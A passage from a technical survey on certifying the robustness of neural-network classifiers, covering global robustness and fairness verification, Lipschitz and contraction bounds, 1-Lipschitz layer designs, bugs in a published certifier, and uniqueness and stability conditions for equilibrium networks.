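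The same method can check fairness if x and x′ differ in a sensitive attribute but are otherwise similar. On the defendants network, the solver found a pair with different ethnicities and different labels, with one label predicted at 96.9% confidence. The solver took almost three hours to prove that no such pair exists with confidence above 99.9%.

Kresse and colleagues avoid the softmax approximation by using logic-gate networks, in which each unit is a Boolean gate with two inputs, such as NAND or XOR. They divide numerical features into buckets and encode the buckets as strings of bits. Each class has its own group of output gates, and its score is the number of 1s in that group. The confidence is the highest score divided by the sum of all the scores. A satisfiability solver can therefore represent two copies of the network exactly.

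They trained networks with three layers of 50 to 300 gates on five datasets, including one with five classes, and searched for the lowest threshold at which each network passed. They found it within an eight-hour limit for most networks, but not for many of the larger ones trained on credit data. Search time depended heavily on the size of the output layer, because more output gates allow more possible confidence values.

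They also checked whether any valid input could reach each threshold they found. On the two-class income data, no valid input could reach the thresholds found when features were allowed to move by four or five buckets, so those guarantees applied to no valid input. When they reran the 2024 tool, some queries took minutes, although the published times were mostly under 60 seconds. They corresponded with its developers but couldn't resolve the discrepancy.

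### Tracking the difference between runs

Bounding the two copies separately ignores how close their inputs are. Suppose a ReLU's input lies between −1 and 1 in both runs, but differs by at most 0.1 between them. Separate bounds place each output between 0 and 1, which allows the outputs to differ by as much as 1. But a ReLU never increases the difference between two inputs, so the outputs can differ by at most 0.1.

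Athavale and colleagues (2026) use this in a tool called TwoSafe, which passes bounds on each run and on their difference through the network together. It represents sets of values as zonotopes, which consist of a centre plus a sum of terms, each multiplied by a free number between −1 and 1. For a feature between 0 and 1 with ε = 0.1, the pair of inputs is

x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b and x′ = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c.

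The shared number a moves both inputs together, while b and c move them separately. Each input can take any value from 0 to 1, and the two never differ by more than 0.1. At the output, a linear program checks for each pair of classes whether the network could confidently assign one input to the first class while assigning the other to the second. The program replaces softmax with the requirement that the top logit exceed every other logit by at least ln(τ/(1 − τ)). This replacement is sound, but it can make a proof fail because some inputs with confidence below the threshold τ also meet the requirement.

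If the check is inconclusive, the tool halves the range of a, b or c and repeats the check on each half. Cutting the input space itself would miss pairs with one input on each side of the cut. The table gives some of the results. Each query had a limit of two hours.

| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | ε | τ | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law students | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | proved, 1.5 s | proved, 2.0 s |
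| Particle classifier (CERN) | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.8 | timed out | proved, 58 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 | proved, 6,742 s | proved, 6,355 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.99 | proved, 182 s | proved, 146 s |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.9 | timed out | proved, 11 s |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.6 | out of memory | violated, 11 s |

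The 2024 method ran out of memory on every activity-recognition query. On the particle and aircraft networks, it either timed out or reported spurious violations. The violation in the last row also shows that the asymmetric condition fails, since any pair that breaks the symmetric condition breaks the asymmetric one too.

The activity-recognition network was the largest, but its training included a penalty on large weights, which tends to make verification easier. The aircraft proofs cover only part of the possible inputs, and Athavale and colleagues found no input in that part on which the network was confident enough for the condition to apply. Those proofs may therefore hold only because the condition never applies, but the tool had no systematic way to search for such inputs, so some may exist.

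Fukuda and colleagues also track differences, but they verify a global version of Katz and colleagues' condition on scores. For a chosen output, any two inputs within ε of each other must give values within δ of each other. A non-constant network can satisfy this condition without abstention or a confidence threshold, but its label may still change between nearby inputs.

The SABRE tool extends branch and bound to pairs of inputs. It splits on which of the two runs has the larger input to a ReLU, rather than on the sign of the ReLU's input. If the first run's input is larger by d, its output is larger by between 0 and d, which is a tighter bound than before the split. In a small example, splitting on the sign bounded the output difference between −0.15 and 0.15, while splitting on which input was larger raised the lower bound to −0.067.

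The experiments covered 817 problems on five networks with 305 to 9,518 neurons, with time limits from 7 minutes to 2 hours. RaVeN, an existing method without branching, solved 115 problems, and SABRE solved another 204, for a total of 39%. On the CIFAR-10 network, ordinary splitting solved up to 31 additional problems, compared with SABRE's 23. SABRE did better on that network at the largest ε, where the differences between runs were larger.

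The image networks are larger than any in the table above, but the image problems covered only pairs of inputs within a small box around one image. The box extended at most 12/256 in each direction, and the two inputs differed by at most 3/256. No result here establishes global robustness for an image classifier over all possible images.

### Empty guarantees, confident errors and unrealistic inputs

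A model that always abstains is globally robust at every ε, as Leino and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore also judge models by certified accuracy, which counts an abstention as a failure. The confidence-based conditions have a less obvious form of this loophole, since a network passes if its confidence never exceeds τ. For example, a classifier with logits x and 0, where x ranges from −5 to 5, reaches a confidence of 99.3%, and at τ = 0.75 it fails the asymmetric condition for any ε above 1.1. Dividing both logits by 5 leaves every label unchanged but lowers the highest confidence to 73%, so the classifier passes at every ε.

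The abstention construction doesn't have this weakness, because dividing the logits by 5 also divides the K values by 5. For confidence-based results, finding one input above the threshold shows only that the guarantee isn't completely empty. The share of real test inputs above the threshold would be more informative.

High confidence also doesn't make a prediction correct, and these conditions, like other stability conditions, ignore the true label. Athavale and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, calibration, which is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. But calibration is measured as an average over data, so a well-calibrated model can still be confident and wrong on some inputs, and an attacker can look for those. The symmetric condition offers no protection if the system acts on low-confidence predictions, because an attacker may still change a confident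 correct answer into an uncertain wrong one.

Another objection is that most possible inputs do not resemble real data, and it is unclear why a digit classifier should have to treat two nearby patterns of noise alike. A network could fail a global test because of inputs that no user would submit.

Izza and Marques-Silva defend testing all inputs. The data a system receives can drift away from its training data, and any estimate of the input distribution is based on a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Strange inputs may be unlikely under the distribution, but they can still occur. This last point is strongest when the system faces an attacker, who has no reason to choose likely inputs.

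Abstention reduces the conflict, because a model can output ⊥ on noise without losing accuracy on real images. Leino and colleagues describe the ideal as a model that abstains only away from the data. For tabular data, explicit rules can exclude impossible inputs. For example, Kresse and colleagues require each categorical feature to have exactly one value, so their solver can't report a violation involving an applicant who is both married and single. Nobody has a comparable rule for distinguishing photographs from other grids of pixels.

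## Contraction: bounding how far outputs can move apart

Most of the definitions so far concern labels. Contraction concerns only distances. A map F is a contraction if

there exists k < 1 such that, for every pair of inputs x and x′, d(F(x), F(x′)) ≤ k · d(x, x′).

The distance on the left is between outputs, and the one on the right is between inputs. For a classifier, F maps inputs to logits, and both distances are usually ℓ2. The condition is then the Lipschitz bound from the first section with L = k < 1. A map that meets the bound with k = 1 is 1-Lipschitz, so it never moves two points further apart.

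The same k has to work for every pair of inputs. The function g(x) = √(1 + x²) brings any two different numbers closer together, but it is not a contraction. Moving from 100 to 101 raises g by 0.99995, and the ratio of the change in g to the change in x gets closer to 1 as x grows, so no k below 1 works for all pairs.

### The case for bounding distances

This kind of bound covers the whole input space, so it requires no test set and no assumption about which inputs the model will receive. It also lets a designer work on one layer at a time, because the layers' factors multiply. A stack of 1-Lipschitz layers is therefore 1-Lipschitz at any depth, and adding one contraction to the stack makes the whole network a contraction.

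As with the abstention method, the factors stay fixed after training, so certifying an input takes only one run of the network. Brau and colleagues consider this the guarantee that requires the least computation of those currently known.

A bound on distances also limits how much an attack can raise the loss, the quantity that training minimises. *Parseval Networks* (Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2017) shows that an attack of size ε can raise the average loss by at most λLε, where λ bounds how fast the loss changes with the logits. For the usual logarithmic loss in ℓ2, λ is at most √2. With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, no attack can raise the average loss by more than 0.71, whatever the margins are.

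### Why k < 1 guarantees no radius

Rescaling the logits leaves the ratio of margin to L unchanged. If a classifier has L = 50 and a margin of 10 at some input, the safe distance there is 10/(√2 · 50) ≈ 0.14. Multiplying every logit by 0.01 reduces L to 0.5, which makes the classifier a contraction, but it also reduces the margin to 0.1, so the safe distance is still 0.14. The decision boundary hasn't moved, so every adversarial example still works.

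Dividing the logits by a large enough constant turns any classifier with a finite L into a contraction. The constants of AlexNet's main layers had a product of roughly 790,000, so dividing the logits by a million would bring the product below 1. The limit on how much an attack can add to the loss doesn't help either, because the increase is small only because the loss is already high. With ten classes, shrinking the logits towards zero makes all the probabilities nearly equal, so the loss without an attack approaches ln 10 ≈ 2.3, the same as for a blind guess.

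A factor below 1 is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a useful radius. A classifier that takes one number x and outputs the logits 0.001x and −0.001x has L = 0.0014, yet moving x from 0.01 to just below zero changes its label. A network with L = 50 and a margin of 100 has a radius of 1.41.

Randomised smoothing is another example. Brau and colleagues point out that if p(x) is the smoothed probability of a class, then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any original classifier. With σ = 2 the constant is at most 0.5, so this score is a contraction even if the original classifier is useless. The certified radius, σΦ⁻¹(p), is the score divided by that bound, and it is large only if p is large.

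It is still useful to fix the constant, because it gives the margin a meaning. In a network with L = 1, a margin of m certifies a radius of m/√2. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer network has a margin of 10.2, which disappears within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.34. For this reason, researchers who want certificates mostly aim for a constant of exactly 1 and then train for large margins. (Contraction matters more for a network's internal states, which the next section covers.)

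### Deep contractive networks and Parseval networks

The early work controlled the constant only approximately. In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Gu and Rigazio (2014) first trained an autoencoder, a network that reproduces its input, to remove adversarial perturbations from MNIST digits. It corrected at least 90% of the errors. But an attacker can treat the autoencoder and the classifier as a single network, and this combined network was easier to fool than the classifier alone. For a convolutional classifier, the average distortion needed fell from 0.095 to 0.038.

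A "deep contractive network" is trained with a penalty on the size of each layer's Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which the layer's outputs change with its inputs. With this penalty, the attack still succeeded on every image, but the average distortion needed to fool the convolutional network rose from 0.095 to 0.106. The network's test error also rose, from 0.9% to 1.2%.

Despite its name, such a network may not be a contraction, because the penalty discourages large rates of change without ruling them out and applies only at the training points. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) notes that researchers have since developed many attacks stronger than the one Gu and Rigazio used.

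Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, constrain the weights instead, so the constraint doesn't depend on the data. A weight matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches vectors in different directions. The largest is its spectral norm, which is the Lipschitz constant of a linear layer in ℓ2. After each training step, the method moves all the singular values slightly towards 1.

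Parseval networks also change the residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. If g is 1-Lipschitz, x + g(x) can double the distance between two inputs, so twelve such blocks in a row could multiply it by 4,096. Parseval networks instead use a weighted average of x and g(x), which is 1-Lipschitz.

Because the adjustment is small, the singular values end up near 1 but not exactly 1. Cisse and colleagues used ordinary regularisation for the last layer and computed no certificates. They measured robustness with a one-step gradient attack, a kind of test that was weak in the LeNet experiments. On CIFAR-100, with perturbations whose ℓ2 norm was 1% of the image's, the Parseval network classified 55.4% of images correctly, compared with 44.6% for an ordinary network. With adversarial training and perturbations of about 2.2%, the Parseval network did worse, at 39.6% against 51.8%.

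### A layer that is exactly 1-Lipschitz

In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019) built layers that satisfy the bound to within numerical error. Each layer has an orthonormal weight matrix, whose singular values all equal 1, followed by an activation that sorts numbers.

To obtain the matrix, they start with an unconstrained matrix A and repeatedly replace it with

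A · (I + ½(I − AᵀA)),

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. This replaces each singular value s with s(3 − s²)/2 and keeps the directions the same. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. If we first scale A so that no singular value exceeds 1, they all converge to 1 unless one starts at zero. The Parseval adjustment is a much weaker version of the same step. Anil and colleagues run two or three iterations each time they use the matrix in training, and 15 or more at the end. They can then store the finished matrix, so the constraint adds no computation when the network is in use.

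The activation, MaxMin, takes the layer's outputs in pairs and puts the larger number of each pair first. It is 1-Lipschitz because sorting never moves two pairs, (a, b) and (c, d), further apart. If both are in the same order, sorting leaves the distance between them unchanged. If a > b but c < d, sorting reduces the squared distance by 2(a − b)(d − c). For example, (3, 1) and (0, 2) are √10 ≈ 3.16 apart, but after sorting they become (3, 1) and (2, 0), which are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart.

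ReLUs are also 1-Lipschitz, but using them when every layer must be 1-Lipschitz can shrink the network's output. For example, the absolute value |x| has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0, and a ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer maps x to the pair (x, −x), which stretches distances by √2, and adding the two results can stretch them by √2 again. Dividing each layer's weights by √2 to meet the constraint reduces the output to |x|/2.

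Anil and colleagues prove that changing the weights cannot avoid this. If every weight matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1, and the activation is 1-Lipschitz, nondecreasing and applied elementwise, then a network with one output and a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere must be linear. A ReLU passes on the full change in its input only while it is on. For the gradient to have length 1 almost everywhere, every ReLU that affects the output must therefore stay on, which makes the network linear.

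MaxMin avoids the problem. The first layer turns x into (x/√2, −x/√2), which preserves distances. Sorting gives (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2). The last layer subtracts the second number from the first and divides by √2, which gives exactly |x|.

The lost slope makes certificates smaller. Suppose a classifier should answer "positive" when |x| > 1, so the true radius at x = 0 is 1. The MaxMin network can compute the score |x| − 1, which is −1 at x = 0, so with L = 1 it certifies the full radius. The ReLU network above computes half that score and certifies only 0.5. Knowing that its true Lipschitz constant is 0.5 would let us certify the full radius, but the layer norms only show that the constant is at most 1.

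ReLUs can work with a different design. Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, propose the layer

z = x − (2/‖W‖²) · Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b),

where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm of W. The subtracted term is a step down the slope of a convex, or bowl-shaped, function. Two points that each take such a step can't move apart unless the step is too long for the curvature of the bowl, and the factor 2/‖W‖² is the longest step that is always safe. With a single input, W = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2 ReLU(x) = −|x|, with no loss of slope.

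Meunier and colleagues trained networks of up to 1,000 such layers. They note that the true constant may be well below 1, which can make the certificates smaller than necessary, a disadvantage compared with orthonormal layers.

Anil and colleagues also prove that networks with sorting activations can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function. Brau and colleagues report a similar result for 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLUs. They caution that the sorting result is for the ℓ∞ norm and doesn't automatically carry over to ℓ2. They also note that such results exist only for functions with one output, while a classifier has an output for each class.

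In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained 1-Lipschitz networks with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet. Their training procedure moves directly from one orthogonal matrix to another, so it needs no correction afterwards. Because convolutions are awkward to constrain, the networks instead use shifts of the image's features, which preserve ℓ2 distances.

Transformers remain difficult to bound because standard attention layers are not Lipschitz. An attention layer averages its inputs using weights that also depend on those inputs, so its sensitivity grows without limit as the inputs grow. On images, the Lipschitz constant is finite because pixel values are bounded, but it can still be very large. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those certified for convolutional networks.

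### Bounding the constant of a trained network

For a network without such layers, the simplest bound on L is the product of the layers' constants. This bound can be far too large because a layer may shrink the direction that the previous layer stretches most. Suppose the first layer multiplies x₁ by 10 and x₂ by 0.1, a ReLU follows, and the second layer multiplies the first coordinate by 0.1 and the second by 10. The network computes ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂), so L = 1, but the product of the layer norms is 10 × 10 = 100.

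Orthogonal layers stretch every direction equally, so this mismatch can't occur between their weight matrices. According to *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), these layers are why the product becomes a meaningful bound.

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is NP-hard. We can show this with the network from the section on certification that encodes a 3-SAT formula. Its score s is 0 at any assignment that satisfies the formula. If no assignment does, s is at least 1 everywhere in the box, because moving away from whole numbers adds at least as much in penalties for fractions as it removes from the penalty for an unsatisfied clause. Adding one more ReLU gives h = ReLU(1 − s). If the formula has no solution, h is zero throughout the box, so its Lipschitz constant there is 0. If the formula has a solution, h equals 1 at any satisfying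 assignment and is lower elsewhere in the box, so the constant is positive. An algorithm that always computed the exact constant in polynomial time would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

Small ReLU networks are still manageable, and Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, lists integer programming among the methods for them. Semidefinite programming gives a compromise between the exact constant and the product. It uses the fact that when the input to a ReLU changes by Δz, its output changes by some Δy between 0 and Δz, so

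Δy · (Δz − Δy) ≥ 0.

The solver tries to add up multiples of these inequalities, one for each ReLU, to prove that the squared change in the output is at most L² times the squared change in the input. Because it considers all the layers together, it can account for directions. In the example above, it proves L = 1 instead of 100.

The drawback is that the problem involves a matrix that grows with the number of neurons. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) reduces the problem's size by splitting the condition into one for each layer and enforcing these on random low-dimensional subspaces during training. In general, a condition that holds on a subspace may fail outside it, so a certificate still requires a sound bound on the trained network.

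Local bounds cover only a ball around one input, where many ReLUs cannot change state. Recall the network with one input and one ReLU whose lead was

g(x) = 2 + x − 16 · max(0, x − 1).

Its steepest slope anywhere is 15, so the global bound certifies a radius of 2/15 ≈ 0.13 at x = 0. Within a distance of 1, the ReLU is off and the slope is 1, so the lead stays positive and the local bound certifies a radius of 1. The true radius is 1.2. The local bound is much better here, but it has to be recomputed for each input, which loses one of the main advantages of a global constant.

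Estimating the local constant by sampling takes less computation. CLEVER, a 2018 method, estimates the steepest slope near an input using the statistics of extreme values. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, report that Goodfellow showed CLEVER can fail to give a valid lower bound on the radius, even in theoretical settings. The steepest slope in a sample can't exceed the true maximum but may be well below it, and underestimating L makes the estimated radius too large.

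### Unsound certifiers and a verified one

The same kind of error can affect certifiers whose theory is sound. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) examined the published code for the abstention method of Leino and colleagues. The code uses power iteration to estimate the spectral norm of a matrix M, which is the most that M can stretch any vector. Power iteration repeatedly multiplies a random vector by MᵀM and measures how much M stretches the result. The estimate approaches the norm from below, so stopping early gives a value that is too small.

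Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration instead. It replaces M with MᵀM, which squares all the singular values, and repeats this n times. It then takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never less than the spectral norm, and takes n more square roots to undo the squarings. The table compares the methods on a matrix that multiplies one coordinate by 3 and the other by 2, so its spectral norm is 3. Power iteration starts from the vector (1, 1).

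| Iterations | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.55 | 3.61 |
| 1 | 2.86 | 3.14 |
| 2 | 2.97 | 3.01 |

Using 2.86 instead of 3 makes the radius about 5% too large. If the same error occurred in each of nine layers, the radius would be more than 50% too large. Power iteration can also get stuck. If it starts from (0, 1), it returns 2 however long it runs.

Tobler and colleagues also found two bugs. One was in the code that keeps the vector's length at 1 during power iteration. To avoid dividing by zero, the program added 10⁻⁹ to the length before dividing by it. With very small weights, this addition was larger than the length, so the estimated norm collapsed.

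Tobler and colleagues exploited it with a version of the rescaling argument. They took an ordinary MNIST network, repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer, and doubled those of the last layer to compensate. This left the network's behaviour essentially unchanged, but the certifier now reported that 98.42% of the test images were both correctly classified and robust at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 images.

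The other bug made the program certify, at every radius, any input whose logits were all equal, even though such an input lies exactly on the decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can search for such an input. Separately, when the weights were extremely small, rounding made the program compute a Lipschitz constant of zero, so it certified everything.

Their replacement is written in Dafny, a language in which the programmer states what each routine must guarantee and a verifier checks that the code meets those guarantees for every possible input. The proof takes a few standard facts of linear algebra as axioms. The program calculates with exact fractions, and wherever it rounds, it adds a bound on the error. It computes the Lipschitz bounds once for each network and then checks each output against them.

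They used a 2021 laptop to run it on three networks trained with Leino and colleagues' method. Fashion-MNIST is a set of clothing images in the same format as MNIST.

| Dataset | Hidden layers | Hidden neurons | ℓ2 radius | Time to compute bounds | Certified | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 | 1,024 | 0.3 | 17 minutes | 95.74% | 95.40% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 12 | 1,664 | 0.25 | 20 minutes | 83.65% | 79.54% |
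| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 1,536 | 0.141 | 19 hours | 46.12% | 35.95% |

After that, each output took about 8 milliseconds to certify. The original program certified at most 0.3 percentage points more images on any of these networks, so the proof reduced certified robustness very little. On MNIST, attacks failed on 97.46% of the images, so the certified share is within 1.72 percentage points of the share that is truly robust.

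The verified program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms (constants added to a layer's outputs), and it doesn't support convolutions. Like many verification algorithms, it also ignores the network's own rounding errors. These errors may matter more for the largest 1-Lipschitz models. Brau and colleagues warn that LipNeXt uses low-precision arithmetic to maintain its constraint during training, so whether its Lipschitz constant is valid depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

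## Contraction in networks defined by fixed points and differential equations

A contraction factor below 1 guarantees little at a classifier's output, because rescaling the logits can always achieve it. The factor matters more inside a network that repeats the same calculation until the result stops changing, because it can determine whether the network has a well-defined answer.

### Networks whose state is an equilibrium

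An equilibrium network has one layer in place of a stack. The layer takes in both the input x and the network's internal state z, and the state has to solve

z = Φ(z, x).

*Monotone operator equilibrium networks* (Winston and Kolter, 2020) defines the state z as the solution of z = σ(Wz + Ux + b), where x is the input and σ is an activation such as a ReLU. A linear readout layer then maps z to logits. The state z is what an infinitely deep network would produce if every layer had the same weights and also received x. Training takes little memory because the gradients depend only on the solution, not on the steps used to find it.

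The equation may have no solution, or several. A single neuron with z = tanh(2z + x) has three solutions whenever x is between about −0.53 and 0.53. At x = 0, they are −0.96, 0 and 0.96. The state then depends on where the solver starts, so one input could get two different labels without any perturbation. Borisevich (2026), in *Certified Inference and Training for Deep Equilibrium Networks*, points out that such a network doesn't define a function until we add a rule for choosing a solution.

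Contraction removes the problem. Suppose there is a k < 1 such that, for every input x and every pair of states z and z′,

‖Φ(z, x) − Φ(z′, x)‖ ≤ k‖z − z′‖.

By the Banach fixed-point theorem, each x then has exactly one solution. We can find it by starting from any z and repeatedly replacing z with Φ(z, x), since each step multiplies the distance to the solution by at most k. Reducing the error by a factor of a million takes at most 132 steps if k = 0.9 and 1,375 if k = 0.99.

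### How far the state can move

Suppose also that Φ is ℓ-Lipschitz in x, so that changing x while holding z fixed changes Φ by at most ℓ times as much. Let z and z′ be the states for inputs x and x′. Both solve their equations, so

‖z − z′‖ = ‖Φ(z, x) − Φ(z′, x′)‖
≤ ‖Φ(z, x) − Φ(z′, x)‖ + ‖Φ(z′, x) − Φ(z′, x′)‖
≤ k‖z − z′‖ + ℓ‖x − x′‖.

Moving the k term to the left and dividing by 1 − k gives

‖z − z′‖ ≤ ℓ/(1 − k) · ‖x − x′‖.

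Contraction inside the network does not make the classifier a contraction, because the change in x enters again at every iteration. These contributions add up to at most ℓ + kℓ + k²ℓ + … = ℓ/(1 − k) times the change in x. With k = 0.9 and ℓ = 1, the state can therefore move ten times as far as the input. The equation z = 0.9z + x reaches this bound, since its solution is z = 10x.

To get a certificate, we add the readout y = Cz + Dx. The logits then have the Lipschitz constant

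L = ‖C‖ · ℓ/(1 − k) + ‖D‖,

and in ℓ∞ the label is safe within m/(2L), where m is the margin. Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Implicit Networks via Non-Euclidean Contractions*, certify their networks this way. If ‖C‖ = 1, D = 0, ℓ = 1 and the margin is 3, the certified radius is 0.15 for k = 0.9 and 0.75 for k = 0.5.

The order of "for all" and "there exists" matters here too. The derivation uses one k for every x. If each x only has its own k(x) < 1, each still has exactly one state, but there may be no finite L. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Expressive Power of Implicit Models*, give the example

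z = z − η(xz − 1), with 0 < η < 1 and x between 0 and 1.

The right-hand side contracts in z with factor 1 − ηx, and the solution is z = 1/x. As x approaches 0, the factor approaches 1 and the solution becomes arbitrarily steep. Its slope has magnitude 100 at x = 0.1 and 10,000 at x = 0.01. Liu and colleagues consider this an advantage because it lets a simple Φ represent a complicated function, and they recommend against forcing one Lipschitz bound on the whole network. Without such a bound, certifying the network requires a separate bound around each input.

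### Conditions on the weights

If σ has a slope between 0 and 1, as ReLU and tanh do, the simplest condition on the weight matrix W that guarantees a unique state is ‖W‖ < 1. This makes Φ a contraction with k = ‖W‖ and ℓ = ‖U‖.

This test rejects many harmless networks. For example, z = ReLU(−5z + x) fails it because ‖W‖ = 5. At x = 6 the only solution is z = 1, but repeatedly applying Φ from z = 0 alternates between 6 and 0 forever because the steps are too long. If we move only a sixth of the way from z towards Φ(z, x), we reach z = 1 in one step.

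Winston and Kolter's condition accepts this network. It requires an m > 0 (a different m from the margin) such that, for every vector v,

vᵀ(I − W)v ≥ m‖v‖₂².

For one neuron this means w ≤ 1 − m, with no lower limit on w. A matrix satisfies the condition exactly when it has the form W = (1 − m)I − AᵀA + B − Bᵀ, so training can adjust A and B freely without violating it.

The condition also bounds how far the state moves. Let Δz and Δx be the changes in the state and the input. The slope inequality for ReLUs from the previous section, added up over all neurons, becomes

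Δzᵀ(WΔz + UΔx − Δz) ≥ 0.

Rearranging gives Δzᵀ(I − W)Δz ≤ ΔzᵀUΔx. The left side is at least m‖Δz‖² and the right side is at most ‖Δz‖ · ‖U‖ · ‖Δx‖. Therefore ‖Δz‖₂ ≤ (‖U‖₂/m) · ‖Δx‖₂, where m takes the place of 1 − k.

That is an ℓ2 bound, and converting it to ℓ∞ can multiply it by the square root of the number of inputs, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. Jafarpour and colleagues therefore developed a condition directly for ℓ∞:

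μ(W) = the largest value, over all rows i, of wᵢᵢ + Σ|wᵢⱼ| (summing over j ≠ i) is below 1.

μ(W) uses wᵢᵢ where the ℓ∞ norm of W uses |wᵢᵢ|, so a large negative diagonal entry makes the condition μ(W) < 1 easier to satisfy. The state's Lipschitz constant is at most ‖U‖/(1 − μ(W)), or ‖U‖ if μ(W) is negative. The norm can also scale each neuron separately, which allows more matrices to satisfy the condition.

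The newest conditions treat the state as the resting point of a differential equation,

dz/dt = −z + σ(Wz + Ux + b).

The right side is zero exactly when z solves the original equation, a correspondence that Jafarpour (2022), in *Robustness of Neural Networks via Non-Euclidean Contraction Theory*, uses to bring in tools from control theory. The equation contracts at rate c > 0 if the distance between any two of its solutions shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ct). Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Contracting Neural Networks*, prove that it does so, for every activation with slopes between 0 and 1, if there are a positive definite matrix P and a positive diagonal matrix Q with

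(P + WᵀQ) Q⁻¹ (P + QW) ⪯ 4(1 − c)P.

The symbol ⪯ means that the right side minus the left has no negative eigenvalues. P defines the norm in which distances shrink, and Q comes from the slope inequality. For a single neuron, the condition reduces to w ≤ 1 − c.

*A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues, 2026) notes that a solver can check the condition in polynomial time, whereas certifying contraction directly for all such activations requires checking 2ⁿ matrix inequalities for n neurons. The table applies the four tests to small matrices, written row by row. The μ column uses the same units for all neurons.

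| W | ‖W‖ < 1 (ℓ2 or ℓ∞) | Monotone condition | μ(W) < 1 | 2026 inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3), (0.3, 0.5) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| (−5, 0.5), (0.5, −5) | no | yes | yes | yes |
| (−9, 9.5), (0, 0.5) | no | no | yes | yes |
| (0, 3), (0, 0) | no | no | no | yes |
| (0, 4), (−4, 0) | no | yes | no | no |

The matrix (0, 3), (0, 0) describes a two-layer network in which one neuron feeds another with weight 3. The network has a unique state, but it fails three of the tests. It satisfies the μ condition if we measure the receiving neuron in units six times as large, which lowers μ to 0.5. But the Lipschitz bound also depends on the units. If the input feeds the sending neuron with weight 1 and the readout takes the receiving neuron's value, the bound is 6/(1 − 0.5) = 12, although the true constant is 3. This is the smallest bound that any choice of units gives. A test can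 therefore prove that the state is unique and still give a poor certificate.

The last matrix comes from Gokhale and colleagues, who prove that its differential equation doesn't contract in any weighted Euclidean norm. Yet it satisfies the monotone condition with m = 1, so its state is unique and moves at most ‖U‖ times as far as the input, which shows that contraction is sufficient but not necessary for a stable state. But simple iteration may fail on such networks. Peaceman–Rachford splitting, which Winston and Kolter use, always converges under the monotone condition, but it has to invert a matrix as large as W, which takes a lot of computation for big networks.

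### The solver's leftover error

A solver stops before it reaches the exact state. Let ẑ be the state it returns, z* the exact one, and r = ‖Φ(ẑ, x) − ẑ‖ the residual, the amount by which ẑ fails to solve the equation. Then

‖ẑ − z*‖ ≤ ‖ẑ − Φ(ẑ, x)‖ + ‖Φ(ẑ, x) − Φ(z*, x)‖ ≤ r + k‖ẑ − z*‖,

so the error in the state is at most r/(1 − k). With k = 0.9, a residual of 0.01 allows an error of 0.1.

We need this bound for a certificate because we calculate the margin from ẑ, while the Lipschitz bound applies to z*. If ‖C‖ = 1 and D = 0, each logit could be wrong by 0.1 and the margin by 0.2. Suppose the computed margin is 0.5 and L = 10. Ignoring the error gives an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5/20 = 0.025, but the exact network is only guaranteed to keep its label within 0.3/20 = 0.015. The implemented network also stops early on the perturbed input, which could reduce the margin by another 0.2. Its guaranteed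 radius is therefore 0.1/20 = 0.005, assuming that the solver meets the same tolerance there.

The residual is easy to calculate, but solvers don't always report it. Winston and Kolter's solvers stop when the relative change in z over one step is small. Multiplying this relative change by the size of z gives the size of the step. If an iteration moves only a sixth of the way towards Φ(z, x), the residual is six times that size.

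Rounding the weights also introduces error. If storing W with fewer bits changes it by a matrix of spectral norm q < m, the monotone condition still holds with m − q in place of m. *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (2026) points out that Winston and Kolter's formula lets a designer train the network with a chosen m.

### Results for equilibrium networks

*Lipschitz Bounded Equilibrium Networks* (2020) extended the monotone approach to networks with a guaranteed Lipschitz constant. The certified constants were close to the largest sensitivities found by attacks, so the bounds were fairly tight. *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification* (2021) still described a Lipschitz bound as the only tool available for certifying equilibrium networks.

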